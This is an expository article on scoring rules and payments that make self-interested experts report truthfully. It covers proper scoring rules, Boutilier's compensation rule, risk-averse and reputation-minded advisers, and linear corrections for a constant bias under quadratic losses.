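# Credible scoring rules for experts with a stake in the decision

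## The problem of advice from an interested expert

Decision-makers often depend on experts who have a stake in the decision. A company's headquarters must choose how much capacity to build for a new product, and only the regional manager knows whether local suppliers and crews can support a large expansion. But she also gains from running a larger division. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) uses this example and describes the same difficulty in government, where a treasury sets the budget of an agency that knows its own programme best and wants more money for it. Researchers who study credible scoring rules ask when a score, such as a payment for accuracy, can make such advice truthful, and which decisions can then follow.

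The subject belongs to game theory and to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules under which self-interested people still produce an intended result. It joins two literatures that developed separately. Since the 1950s, statisticians have worked out how to pay a forecaster so that she does best by reporting honestly, assuming she cares only about the payment. Economists, following *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), have studied experts who care about the decision, usually assuming that nobody pays them for what they say.

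### A running example

The state is the fact that determines the best decision. It is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The expert sees the state, but the receiver, who makes the decision, does not. She sends a report r, and he then chooses an action, a number a. He wants the action to equal the state, so his loss is (a − θ)². She wants the action to exceed the state by a constant bias b = 0.1, so her loss is (a − θ − 0.1)². Both losses are quadratic, so doubling the distance from the preferred action quadruples the loss. The expert's stake is what she gains or loses from the action itself, excluding any payment for her report.

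Suppose the receiver believes every report and sets a = r. In state 0.5, an honest report leaves the expert with a loss of 0.01. Reporting 0.6 instead reduces her loss to zero and raises the receiver's from zero to 0.01. She gains by adding 0.1 in every state up to 0.9, and above that, if reports stop at 1, she reports 1. If the receiver subtracts 0.1 from every report to correct for this, an expert who expects the correction adds 0.2. No fixed correction works as long as she can keep raising her reports to offset it.

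Crawford and Sobel showed that when messages do not directly affect payoffs, the expert in equilibrium reveals only which of several intervals contains the state. With b = 0.1 there can be at most two intervals, divided at 0.3. Under quadratic losses, if the receiver's beliefs about the state have mean m and variance v, his expected loss from action a is (a − m)² + v, so he sets a = m. He therefore takes the midpoint of the interval he is told, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". An expert who sees exactly 0.3 would like the action 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so she is indifferent. She prefers 0.15 in any lower state and 0.65 in any higher one.

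The receiver in this account lacks commitment, the ability to bind oneself in advance to a payment, a decision rule or a way of reporting. With it, he could, for instance, promise to let the expert choose any action up to 0.9.

### Paying for an honest forecast

Statistical work on this subject starts with an expert who has no stake in the decision. Suppose a mayor wants to know the probability of rain on Saturday, and a forecaster who believes it is p reports q. A scoring rule sets her payment based on her report and whether it rains. If she cares only about the payment, the rule is proper when reporting p maximises her expected payment, and strictly proper when every other report gives her a lower one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to Good in 1952 and credit Winkler and Murphy with the term in 1968.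 Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, note that such a payment is called incentive compatible in mechanism design, meaning that the expert has no incentive to lie.

The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which Brier proposed in 1950. In the yes-or-no version that Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, write out, the forecaster suffers a penalty of (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it stays dry. Her expected penalty is

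p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

= p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Her report q enters only the last term, (q − p)², which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper. Lying raises her expected penalty by the squared distance between her report and her true belief. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.4 expects a penalty of 0.30, compared with 0.21 if she reports honestly. The difference is 0.09, or 0.3². The remaining term, p(1 − p), measures how uncertain the event is, and she cannot reduce it by changing her report.

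A penalty can elicit a truthful numerical estimate in the same way as a probability. If the state θ will later become known and the penalty is (r − θ)², an expert whose beliefs have mean m and variance v expects to lose v + (r − m)², so she reports m. This penalty equals the receiver's own loss in the running example. More generally, *The geometry of proper scoring rules* (Dawid, 2006) derives a proper scoring rule from any decision problem with a loss function. The expert's penalty is the loss that results when the receiver takes the action that is best according to her report. Reporting her true belief leads to the action with the lowest expected loss under that belief, so she cannot gain by reporting a different one.

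A simpler rule pays the forecaster the probability she gave to whatever occurs, which is q if it rains and 1 − q if it stays dry. Her expected payment changes with q at the constant rate 2p − 1, so a forecaster who believes 0.7 does best to report 1. Gneiting and Raftery give this linear score as an example of a rule that is intuitively appealing but improper. The quadratic rule, −(r − θ)², expands to 2rθ − r² − θ². The last term does not depend on the report, so a payment of 2rθ − r² creates the same incentives. For any given report, that payment is affine in the state, meaning linear plus a constant. A score can therefore reward honest reporting while being affine in the state, but not while being linear in the report.

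The quadratic rule is one member of a large family. Take any strictly convex function G of the probability, a curve that bends upward everywhere, and let G(p) be what an honest forecaster with belief p expects to earn. To find the payments for a report q, draw the tangent to the curve at q. Its height at probability 1 is the payment if it rains, and its height at probability 0 is the payment if it does not. A forecaster who believes p and reports q expects the height of that tangent at p. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so she expects less than G(p), and the shortfall is

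D(p, q) = G(p) − G(q) − G′(q)(p − q).

This quantity is the expected reward that the expert gives up by misreporting, and mathematicians call it the Bregman divergence of G. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) draw it for a belief of 0.7 and a report of 0.4, as the vertical gap at 0.7 between the curve and its tangent at 0.4. With more than two outcomes, a tangent plane replaces the tangent line. Conversely, Gneiting and Raftery show that every proper rule comes from a convex function in this way, apart from irregular cases with infinite payments.

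Setting G(p) = p² − p gives back the quadratic rule and its squared distance. The logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to the actual outcome, comes from G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The choice of rule determines which lies are penalized most. Reporting 0.4 with a belief of 0.7 reduces the expert's expected payment by about 0.18 under the logarithmic rule, twice the quadratic figure. Reporting 0.001 with a belief of 0.01 reduces it by about 0.014 under the logarithmic rule and 0.00008 under the quadratic one, a ratio of more than 170. The logarithmic penalty also depends on direction, since reporting 0.7 with a belief of 0.4 reduces the expected payment by about 0.19 rather than 0.18.

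Scores for an average have the same structure. They include scores for probabilities, because the probability of an event is the mean of a variable that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, reviews Savage's 1971 result that the penalties under which the mean is the best report are the Bregman functions. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) gives their current form, φ(θ) − φ(r) − φ′(r)(θ − r) for a strictly convex φ, under mild regularity conditions. Squared error is the only one, up to a multiplicative constant, that penalizes overstatement and understatement equally.

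### What a stake does to a proper rule

A proper scoring rule protects the receiver only if the expert cares about nothing but the payment. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and rent a banquet hall otherwise. The forecaster, who may be related to the hall's owner, maximises her net score, which is the payment for her report plus her stake in the mayor's resulting action. Suppose the mayor rents the hall whenever the forecast probability of rain is 0.5 or more, and the forecaster believes it is 0.45. Under the quadratic rule, reporting 0.5 lowers her expected payment by 0.05², or 0.0025. If the rental is worth more to her than that, she will lie. If her belief were further below the threshold, the same stake might not be enough to make her lie, because the expected loss grows with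 the square of the gap between her report and her belief.

In the running example the stake varies smoothly with the report, and a proper penalty again does only part of the work. Let the receiver believe what he hears, let the state become known afterwards, and charge the expert k(r − θ)² in the same units as her stake. She now chooses r to minimise

k(r − θ)² + (r − θ − 0.1)²,

and she overstates by 0.1/(1 + k). A penalty with k = 1 halves the exaggeration to 0.05, and k = 9 brings it down to 0.01, but no finite penalty removes it. Close to the truth a small lie costs almost nothing under any smooth proper rule, while the expert's gain from a slightly higher action is already rising at a steady rate. Honesty requires a payment that offsets the stake as well as punishing error, which is possible when the receiver knows the stake.

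### Payments, messages and ratings

A score here is a payment. Economists also use the word for two other things, and a result about one of the three needs further argument before it can be applied to the others.

*Simple Communication* (Bizzotto and Hancart, 2025) is about an expert who knows a state with several dimensions but can send the receiver only one number. The score is her rule for compressing the state into that number, and no money changes hands. If the state consists of the right budgets for two products, she might send the first budget, the sum, or the difference, and each choice is a different score. She picks the number based on the action it will trigger. Bizzotto and Hancart find that this causes problems even when she and the receiver have identical payoffs.

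*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) models a lender who wants his decision to match a borrower's quality but sees only her credit score, which an intermediary computes from her data. The borrower makes no report, but she can change the data. For example, spreading her spending over several credit cards lowers her credit utilisation rate and improves her score without making her any less likely to default. She corresponds to the expert because she alone knows what her data would look like undistorted and how easily she can distort them. She has a stake in the decision because she prefers a higher one whatever her quality.

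### How interests differ

The expert in the running example has a constant bias. Her ideal action lies 0.1 above the receiver's in every state, so he knows the direction and size of their disagreement before she speaks.

An expert and a decision-maker can also disagree because they differ in how sensitive they are to a state. In the model of Jain and Roy, headquarters wants capacity θ + w₁s and the manager wants θ + w₂s, where θ stands for local conditions, s for future demand, and w₂ is larger than w₁. The gap between their ideals is (w₂ − w₁)s. If the weights are 1 and 1.5, the gap is 0.1 when demand is 0.2 and 0.3 when demand is 0.6. Neither side knows demand when the manager gives her advice, so only the expected gap matters. After any public forecast of demand, their conversation is therefore the running example with the expected gap in place of b. The manager can still credibly distinguish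 low local conditions from high ones if the expected gap is 0.1, but she can convey nothing if it is 0.3. Good news about demand can thus stop headquarters from learning about local conditions, even though the forecast contains no information about them. If the expert observes the state to which she is more sensitive, the gap varies with what she knows. *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* (Dilmé 2022) analyses small biases that depend on the state in this way.

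Two people may agree on the ideal action in every state and still have a reason to mislead each other if they put different weights on the dimensions of a decision. *Communicating about Endogenous Issues* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2026) describes a firm's owner and a manager who agree on the right budget for each of two products, but the owner cares mostly about the first product and the manager about the total. They would have no conflict if the owner could take in both figures, because the same pair of budgets brings both their losses to zero, but he has time for only one. Measure the right budgets as deviations x₁ and x₂ from their averages, and suppose the owner uses the manager's figure m to set the first budget and leaves the second at its average. A manager who cares only about the total then has the loss (m − x₁ − x₂)², so she reports x₁ + x₂, which overstates the first product's figure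 whenever the second needs more than its average.

### Truthful reports and credible actions

A truthful report is of limited use if the receiver will not act on it as the expert expects. The following terms distinguish the expert's incentives from the receiver's. A decision rule is implementable if it results from the expert's best choice under some available score. The expert's action set contains all the actions she can bring about by varying her report. A score or an action set is credible if the expert gains nothing by misreporting and the receiver, believing the report, wants to take the action it indicates.

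If the receiver promises to let the expert choose any action up to 0.9, she takes θ + 0.1 in states below 0.8 and 0.9 in the others, so that rule is implementable. It is not credible, because choosing 0.6 reveals that the state is 0.5, and the receiver would then take 0.5 if he were free to reconsider. The two-message arrangement, with actions 0.15 and 0.65, needs no promise. The expert picks the action she prefers, and each is the best the receiver can do with what he has learned. This arrangement is credible, but it transmits far less information. Ball finds a similar tension in ratings. A receiver who reacts less to some feature of the data discourages people from distorting it, which makes the feature more informative, so he wants to react to it more.

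A good decision does not always need an accurate number. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) describe a forecaster who predicts 0.4 on days when rain comes 20 per cent of the time, and 0.6 on days when it comes 80 per cent of the time. A listener who acts as if the forecasts were correct loses nothing by the error if he carries an umbrella at 0.5 or more, but one who carries it at 0.3 or more would take it on the 0.4 days, when the true chance of rain is below his threshold. With enough experience, either listener can learn to read 0.4 as 0.2. A receiver acts on what he thinks a report means, and in a credible arrangement he has to be right about that.

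### What decides each case

Paying an expert for accuracy requires an outcome to compare the report with. Boutilier assumes that the mayor and the forecaster learn on Saturday whether it rained, wherever the ceremony takes place. But often the outcome can be observed only if the receiver takes a particular action. An employer who rejects a candidate does not find out how she would have performed, so an adviser who talked him out of hiring her cannot be proved wrong.

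In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study a receiver who inherits a score, such as a public benchmark or a supervisory audit standard. The score typically belongs to someone else and changes slowly. In their setting, no side payment can cancel the reporter's stake, and the receiver can change only how he decides.

If the receiver can pay the expert, the design of the payment depends on what he knows about her stake. The running example assumes he knows that b is exactly 0.1. Boutilier shows that a receiver who is uncertain of the expert's interests cannot in general guarantee a truthful report. He can bound how much she gains by lying, how far her report strays from her belief, and how much he loses as a result. These bounds tighten as the net score becomes more sharply curved near the points where his decision would change.

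Finally, these models differ in who can commit, and to what. Jain and Roy compare three arrangements in which the expert talks to the receiver directly, the expert talks through a mediator, or the receiver commits in advance to an action for each report. With the best mediator, the receiver's loss rises steeply as the expert's bias grows from zero and then levels off. With a binding action rule, the loss rises slowly at first, because a cap on the expert's choice works well when the bias is small. In Ball's model, the intermediary commits to a formula, but the lender can use the score as he likes. In Bizzotto and Hancart's model, neither side can commit, and although the expert and receiver want exactly the same thing, they end up worse off than if the expert could have committed to a score beforehand.

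## Payments that offset a known stake

A forecaster who wants the mayor to rent a banquet hall may exaggerate the chance of rain, even under a proper scoring rule. The mayor can prevent this by paying her according to a proper rule and then deducting whatever his decision was worth to her. Boutilier calls this payment a compensation rule. He proves that it makes an honest forecast her best choice, and that every payment with this effect has the same form.

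### Why an ordinary proper rule fails at the switching point

Let p be the forecaster's true belief about the probability of rain, and let the mayor switch from the park to the hall at a forecast of 0.5, as before. Suppose the hall is worth 0.3 to her in any weather, while the park is worth 0.4 if it stays dry and nothing if it rains. These figures are in the same units as her payment. Her expected stake in each decision is a straight line in p:

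hall: 0.3

park: 0.4(1 − p).

The lines cross at p = 0.25, so she prefers the hall whenever the chance of rain is higher than that. The mayor rents it only if the chance is at least 0.5, and they therefore disagree when it is between 0.25 and 0.5.

Under the quadratic rule, the mayor pays her 1 − (1 − q)² if it rains and 1 − q² if it stays dry, where q is her reported probability of rain. If she believes 0.49 and reports 0.5, her expected payment falls by 0.01², or 0.0001, but the mayor switches to the hall and her expected stake rises from 0.204 to 0.3. She therefore lies, as she does at every belief between about 0.33 and 0.5. Multiplying the payments by 100 shrinks this range, but she still lies at beliefs between about 0.47 and 0.5. Under any proper rule, the expected payment she loses by reporting 0.5 falls to zero as her true belief approaches 0.5, while her gain from changing the decision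 stays close to 0.1.

### Deriving the compensation rule

Because the forecaster maximises her expected net score, honesty requires the net score to be proper, and the payment alone need not be. Boutilier's construction starts from the net score and works back to the payment. Choose any proper scoring rule S(q, x), where x is the weather. Let d(q) be the decision that the mayor takes after report q, and let b(d, x) be the value of decision d to the forecaster in weather x. Then pay her

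C(q, x) = S(q, x) − b(d(q), x).

When she adds her stake to this payment, the two b terms cancel and she is left with S(q, x), which rewards honesty.

In the example, a forecast below 0.5 earns the quadratic payment, minus 0.4 if the day is dry. A forecast of 0.5 or more earns the quadratic payment minus 0.3, whatever the weather. If she believes the probability is 0.49, her expected net score is 0.7501 for an honest report and 0.75 for reporting 0.5. Lying still lowers that score by only 0.0001, but she no longer gains anything from it.

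A risk-neutral forecaster responds only to the difference between the two deductions, because she cannot change the weather. The mayor could therefore deduct nothing after a forecast below 0.5. After a higher forecast, he would deduct 0.3 if it rains and add 0.1 if it stays dry. If her belief is 0.5, the expected deduction is 0.1, which equals her gain from the switch.

The converse also holds. If some payment makes honesty optimal at every belief, then that payment plus her stake is a proper score, so it comes from a convex function through the tangent construction. Subtracting the stake gives the formula above. If the function is strictly convex, honesty is her only optimal choice. With two decisions, the deduction jumps at 0.5, so the payment cannot be linear in the report. It can take a much simpler form when actions are continuous and losses are quadratic.

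### Participation and cost

The quadratic version gives the forecaster a net score of at least 0.75, although neither decision is worth more than 0.4 to her. The mayor could reduce every payment by the same amount without affecting her honesty, but if he reduces them too far, she may refuse to forecast.

Boutilier distinguishes two participation conditions. Weak participation requires an honest forecaster's expected payment to be at least zero, but she may still prefer not to take part. Suppose she believes the probability is 0.4 and the rule gives her an expected net score of 0.27, made up of the park's value to her, 0.24, and an expected payment of 0.03. If she thinks the mayor will rent the hall when he has no forecast, she can get 0.3 by staying silent. Strong participation prevents this by requiring her expected net score to be at least the value of her favourite decision, whatever she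 expects the mayor to do without her forecast.

The cheapest rule that satisfies strong participation pays the expert what her favourite decision, as implied by her forecast, would have been worth to her, minus what the actual decision was worth to her. In the example, it pays nothing for forecasts below 0.25 or for those of 0.5 and above, because she gets the decision she prefers. For forecasts in between, it pays her 0.3 if it rains and charges her 0.1 if it stays dry. If all beliefs are equally likely, this costs the mayor 0.0125 on average. The largest single payment is 0.3, which is the most that the two decisions' values to her can differ in the same weather.

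This cheapest rule is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.4 expects a net score of 0.3 whether she reports 0.4 or 0.9, so the mayor must trust her to report truthfully when she is indifferent. He can break the tie by adding a small multiple of the quadratic payment. Boutilier advises receivers to look for experts whose interests match their own, whose stakes are small compared with the receiver's, or whom they can require to forecast, such as their employees. An expert who always prefers the decision the receiver would make anyway gets no payment under the cheapest rule.

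Boutilier's receiver ignores the payment when he decides. A mayor who pays from his own budget might not, because he can deduct more when the forecaster gets a decision she values more. If the hall is worth 2 more to him than the park in rain and 2 less in dry weather, he chooses the hall when the chance of rain is above 0.5 if he ignores payments, but above about 0.477 if he counts the deductions. The forecaster stays honest as long as he deducts her stake in whichever decision he takes, since her net score is then the same for both. But his decision now maximises their combined interests rather than his own.

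### Knowing the stake, the policy and the outcome

The deduction fully removes the forecaster's incentive to lie only if the mayor estimates her stake accurately. If the hall is worth 0.35 to her and he deducts 0.3, she still gains 0.05 when he chooses it. Under the quadratic rule, she then reports 0.5 whenever her true belief is between about 0.28 and 0.5. Boutilier shows that if the receiver knows each of her values to within an interval of width δ, and always deducts the midpoint, she can gain at most δ by lying. Because the quadratic rule penalizes small lies so lightly, even a small δ can permit a large misreport.

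The expert does not have to know the receiver's policy in advance. The mayor can keep his threshold secret, announce the score S, and promise to deduct her stake in whatever he decides. She only needs to verify the decision afterwards. With an ordinary proper rule and no deduction, secrecy makes her less sure that a given lie will change the decision, but if she thinks the threshold is probably near 0.5, she still has a reason to round 0.49 up.

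Boutilier also suggests that the receiver could choose at random, giving better decisions a higher probability, so that the expert's stake varies smoothly with her report. He argues that a sufficiently curved score could then make her honest. But a smooth score cannot do this without a deduction, for the same reason that no finite penalty removed the exaggeration in the running example. Random choice can make her lies smaller, but the receiver will sometimes take the worse decision.

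The mayor must also observe the weather, both to score the forecast and to calculate the deduction. If he can't, he can sometimes still get the decision he wants. Suppose he pays 0.1 for any forecast below 0.5 and nothing otherwise. The park plus the payment is worth 0.4(1 − p) + 0.1 to the forecaster, which exceeds 0.3 when p is below 0.5, so she now prefers the park at the same beliefs he does. He learns only which side of 0.5 her belief is on, which is all he needs to decide. This works because rain makes the park less attractive to both of them. If the park were worth 0.2 to her in any weather, the payment of 0.1 would leave her indifferent at every belief, and no payment based on the report alone could make her reveal anything reliably. Further problems arise when the receiver sees an outcome only for the action he chose.

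### Risk-averse experts

So far the forecaster has cared only about expected values. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) considers an analyst who has no stake in the decision and believes that a project will succeed with probability 0.75. Under a quadratic rule with a maximum payment of 100, an honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 0.5 pays 75 in either case. A sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers the certain 75, and a mildly risk-averse one moves her report partway towards 0.5.

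In their model, an amount of money z gives the analyst utility −e^(−αz), where α measures her risk aversion. If the maximum payment is one unit of money and α = 1, she values an even chance of the maximum or nothing at about 0.38, and her best report in the example is about 0.68. A receiver who knows α can correct for her risk aversion. She wants to minimise the expected value of e^(−αs), where s is her payment, so honesty is optimal when these transformed payments form a proper penalty. Liu and Saona prove that every proper rule for such an analyst has this form. The tangents touch a positive concave function from above, rather than a convex function from below as in the risk-neutral case.

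Given any proper score h between 0 and 1, one suitable payment is

s = −(1/α) ln[1 − (1 − e^(−α))h].

With α = 1 and the quadratic score as h, an honest report of 0.75 pays about 0.90 after success and 0.32 after failure. She values this gamble at 0.72, which is more than the certain 0.64 she would now get for reporting 0.5, so she prefers to be honest. The same correction works alongside Boutilier's deduction if her stake is worth a known sum of money in each outcome. The receiver pays her s minus the value of her stake in the outcome that occurs, so her total income is s.

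If the receiver does not know α, he can learn much less from ordinary payments. Liu and Saona show that a rule that is proper for every degree of risk aversion can reveal only whether the expert's belief is above or below one half. Apart from some freedom in payments for reports of 0 or 1, the payment either does not depend on the report or takes one of two fixed values, the higher if the outcome she called more likely occurs and the lower if it does not. This is enough for the mayor because he switches at 0.5, but it would not be if he switched at 0.3.

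Suppose every payment must lie between 0 and 1, and the goal is to find the proper rule that gives the analyst the strongest incentive to do costly research. With two outcomes, there is always an optimal rule whose payments change only when her report crosses the prior, the probability that both sides assign to success before any research. For example, suppose the prior is 0.5 and research will move her belief to 0.25 or 0.75. The rule pays 1 if she reports above 0.5 and success follows, or below 0.5 and failure follows, and 0 otherwise. A risk-neutral analyst will spend up to 0.25 on the research. If her risk aversion α is 0.69, she will spend slightly more, about 0.263, but the amount falls to zero as α grows without limit.

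This optimal rule may not suit the decision. If the prior were 0.2 and the receiver changed the decision at 0.5, reports of 0.4 and 0.6 would pay the same in every outcome, so the analyst would have no incentive to distinguish them. Boutilier's analysis supports strong penalties near the point where the decision changes, and that point may be far from the prior.

### How people respond to scoring rules

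Experimenters often avoid the problem of unknown risk aversion by paying people in chances to win a prize. Under the binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui introduced in 2013, a report determines the probability of winning a fixed sum. Anyone who wants the best overall chance of winning should report honestly, whatever their attitude to risk.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this rule on students at the University of Pittsburgh. They told participants the probability that a computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report that probability for a chance to win $8. The experimenters therefore knew which reports were honest. When participants saw how each report affected their chances, 41.5 per cent of reports were false. When they were told only that honesty gave the best chance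 of winning, 21.7 per cent were false. For probabilities other than 0.5, the two rates were 52.8 and 20.3 per cent.

When participants could see the incentives, their false reports tended towards 0.5. Their attitudes to risk did not predict who would misreport. In a separate treatment that did not mention beliefs, participants chose among the pairs of winning chances, and most failed to choose the best pair. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning for each report removed the tendency towards 0.5, but 32.5 per cent of reports were still false.

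Small penalties may explain part of this. If the true probability is 0.8, a participant who reports it honestly wins 84 per cent of the time and one who reports 0.7 wins 83 per cent, so the error costs 8 cents on average. Because the penalty for a small misreport is so low, a modest stake can also outweigh a quadratic rule's incentive for honesty near a decision threshold. However, these participants had no stake in a decision, and a professional forecaster with more money involved might study the payments more carefully.

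In *Eliciting Beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2010) examine a stake in the event itself, such as a bonus that the forecaster receives if it rains, wherever the ceremony takes place. If she is risk-neutral, the bonus does not affect her report, because she cannot influence the weather. If she is risk-averse, extra money is worth less to her when it rains, since she already has the bonus, so she lowers her forecast of rain to earn more from the scoring rule on dry days. Under the quadratic rule, a bonus of half the maximum payment leads her to understate every probability above 0.25 and below 1.

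Part of an experiment with 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, tested this prediction. Participants chose payments for events decided by two dice. As predicted, those who would receive a bonus if an event occurred reported significantly lower probabilities. In another treatment, payments ten times as large made the distortions worse. The earlier shortcut of deducting only the difference between the two decisions is therefore unsafe with a risk-averse expert, because her income still depends on the weather and she may use her forecast to insure it.

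The binarized rule, which pays in chances to win a prize, does not fully solve this problem either. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that the rule still assumes the expert's preferences do not depend on the outcome. A risk-averse forecaster who gets a bonus if it rains violates this assumption, because the prize adds less to her well-being when she already has the bonus.

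### When the stake is a reputation

An adviser's reputation gives her a stake that the receiver cannot look up, because the damage from a failed recommendation depends on how confident observers think she was when she made it, and hence on their beliefs about her strategy. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) studies an adviser who privately learns the probability that a risky project will succeed and then recommends either the project or a safe alternative. The organisation commits to carrying out the project if she recommends it. Apart from her reputation, she and the organisation agree about which projects are worth attempting.

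Nobody, including the adviser, knows whether her ability is high or low. Observers revise their opinion of it after a risky project succeeds or fails, but they learn nothing about it from a safe recommendation. In the paper's numerical example, the chance that she has high ability starts at 0.5, and a project is worth attempting if its chance of success is at least 0.5. Suppose observers believe she recommends projects whose chance of success is above a cutoff of about 0.508. A success then raises her reputation, which is their estimate of the chance that she has high ability, to 0.56, and a failure lowers it to 0.40. Her reputation still averages 0.5 over all the projects she recommends. But a project right at the cutoff is less likely to succeed than the average recommended project, so recommending it lowers her expected reputation to 0.48, and she would rather choose the safe alternative.

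The loss depends on the cutoff that observers expect. If they thought the adviser recommended only projects with at least a 0.7 chance of success, a failure would lower their estimate to about 0.25. Boutilier's formula takes the value of each decision as given, but here the organisation must choose a cutoff, work out the resulting reputations, and then find payments that make the adviser want to use that cutoff.

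The cheapest contract that offsets a known stake pays the adviser only when a recommended project fails. If D is the extra incentive she needs to recommend a project whose chance of success equals the cutoff c, the payment after failure is D/(1 − c). The proof compares each payment's effect at the cutoff with its overall cost. In the example, a project at the cutoff succeeds 50.8 per cent of the time, while recommended projects overall succeed 62.9 per cent of the time. A success bonus therefore goes mostly to projects she would have recommended anyway, whereas a payment after failure goes disproportionately to projects near the cutoff, where she needs the incentive. The failure payment costs about 39 per cent less than a success bonus with the same effect. The argument does not depend on risk aversion, and the failure payment is cheaper for any continuous distribution of the adviser's confidence.

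Lukyanov and colleagues show that, under their signal model, the required failure payment falls steadily as the cutoff rises if the adviser's direct gain from success is large enough compared with her concern for reputation. A given payment then supports only one cutoff, and the same contract would not support a different one even if observers expected it. This result covers every strategy in which she sometimes recommends each option. An outcome in which she always recommends the safe option is still possible if observers would draw sufficiently harsh conclusions from an unexpected risky recommendation, and excluding it requires a further assumption about their beliefs.

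The organisation never chooses to remove all of the adviser's excess caution. A project at the efficient cutoff of 0.5 only breaks even, so the organisation loses almost nothing by giving up a few projects just above it, and it saves more than that in failure payments. Without a contract the adviser would use a cutoff of about 0.525, and the best contract lowers it to 0.508. At that cutoff, the organisation would want to follow her advice even without committing to it, because the projects she recommends succeed often enough to be worth carrying out and those she rejects would succeed only about 38 per cent of the time on average. It must still commit to the payment after failure.

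If internal rules cap failure payments, the organisation should pay up to the cap and use success bonuses for the rest. It can also reduce the need for payments by having a reviewer veto some bad projects in confidence, so that outsiders cannot tell a veto from safe advice. In the example, this advantage over a public veto has been shown only when review is weak. Once the reviewer catches about 5 per cent of bad projects, the adviser no longer needs encouragement at that cutoff.

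The cost advantage of failure pay also assumes that these payments are added to a fixed salary. If the organisation could lower the adviser's base salary in return, the two kinds of contract might cost the same. A more serious limitation is the assumption that the adviser does not know her own ability. Chen showed in 2015 that an adviser who does know it may recommend too many risky projects, in which case paying her after failures would encourage her to do so.

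## When a linear payment is enough under quadratic losses

Under quadratic losses, a constant bias has the same effect as a commission. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, studies financial advisers who want to serve the investor well but also earn a percentage of whatever the client invests. Suppose an adviser loses (a − θ)² when the action a misses the state θ, and earns a commission of 2b per unit of a. Her payoff is

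−(a − θ)² + 2ba = −(a − θ − b)² + 2bθ + b².

She cannot affect the last two terms, so she prefers the action θ + b, as the expert in the running example does. A charge of 2b per unit cancels the commission, so she wants the same action as the receiver. That charge is linear in her report, so it is much simpler than the payments a mayor needs when his decision changes abruptly at a threshold.

### A constant bias

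Let the expert's belief about the state have mean m and variance v, and let the receiver set the action equal to her report r. Her expected loss is

v + (r − m − b)² = v + (r − m)² − 2b(r − m) + b².

The term (r − m)² is smallest when r = m, so her only incentive to lie comes from −2b(r − m), which is linear in r. If the state θ later becomes known, the receiver can cancel this linear term in expectation by paying her −2b(r − θ). Her expected net loss is then v + (r − m)² + b², so she reports m, and her expected payment is zero.

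With b = 0.1, she pays 0.2 per unit of overstatement and receives 0.2 per unit of understatement. In state 0.5, reporting 0.6 would save her the loss of 0.01 from action 0.5, but she would pay 0.02.

A payment that is linear in the report cannot make a disinterested forecaster honest, but it works here because the stake supplies the curvature that the payment lacks. Boutilier's compensation rule leads to the same payment. If the receiver scores accuracy by −(r − θ)² and deducts the expert's stake, he pays

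−(r − θ)² + (r − θ − b)² = −2b(r − θ) + b².

The squares cancel, leaving a linear payment and a constant.

### What the charge costs when nobody observes the state

The payment −2b(r − θ) depends on the state only through the term 2bθ, which the expert cannot influence. The receiver can therefore drop that term and charge her 2b per unit of the report. She still reports her estimate m, and he never needs to learn the state. But an honest expert now pays 2bm, whereas with the term included she paid nothing on average. In the running example, she pays 0.2 times her estimate, or 0.1 on average across all states.

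The receiver could return this money as a fixed salary of 0.1. If the expert accepts the contract before she learns the state, she breaks even on average and he gets full information at no net cost. If she can still walk away after learning it, she may do so in high states. In state 0.9, for example, she would owe 0.18 and receive only 0.1.

Her incentives would be the same if she destroyed the money instead of handing it over. *Relational Communication* (2019) distinguishes the two in a model where an expert uses payments to signal what she knows. Only destroying the money reduces total welfare.

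*Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment* (Krishna and Morgan, 2004) assumes that nobody can verify the state and that the receiver cannot fine the expert. The smallest payment that makes her fully honest is then 2b(1 − r), which falls to zero at the highest report. If all states are equally likely, the payment averages b, or 0.1 in the running example. This is more than the information is worth, because a receiver who took no advice and always chose 0.5 would lose only 1/12, or about 0.083.

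Verification would reduce the payment needed for honesty, even without fines. If the expert knows the state exactly and the receiver will learn it, the receiver can offer her a prize of slightly more than b² = 0.01 for an exactly correct report. Lying can gain her at most b², because that is her whole loss from an honest report. The prize would not work for an expert with an uncertain estimate, because she would almost never win it.

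### When the disagreement depends on the state

Now let the expert's ideal action be λθ + b, where λ measures how strongly it responds to the state θ. The bias is constant when λ = 1. If λ = 0.5 and b = 0.2, she wants 0.2 when the receiver wants 0, agrees with him at 0.4, and wants 0.7 when he wants 1. Without payments she would overstate low values and understate high ones.

To find a payment T(r) that depends only on the report, write out the part of her expected net score that she can influence:

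T(r) − (r − λm − b)².

Honesty requires this to have a slope of zero at r = m, whatever m is. The payment must therefore have slope 2(1 − λ)r − 2b at every report, which gives

T(r) = (1 − λ)r² − 2br,

plus any constant. With this payment, her expected net score equals −λ(r − m)² plus terms that do not depend on r. Honesty is her only best choice if λ is positive. If λ is zero, she is indifferent among all reports, and if λ is negative, honesty is the worst of them.

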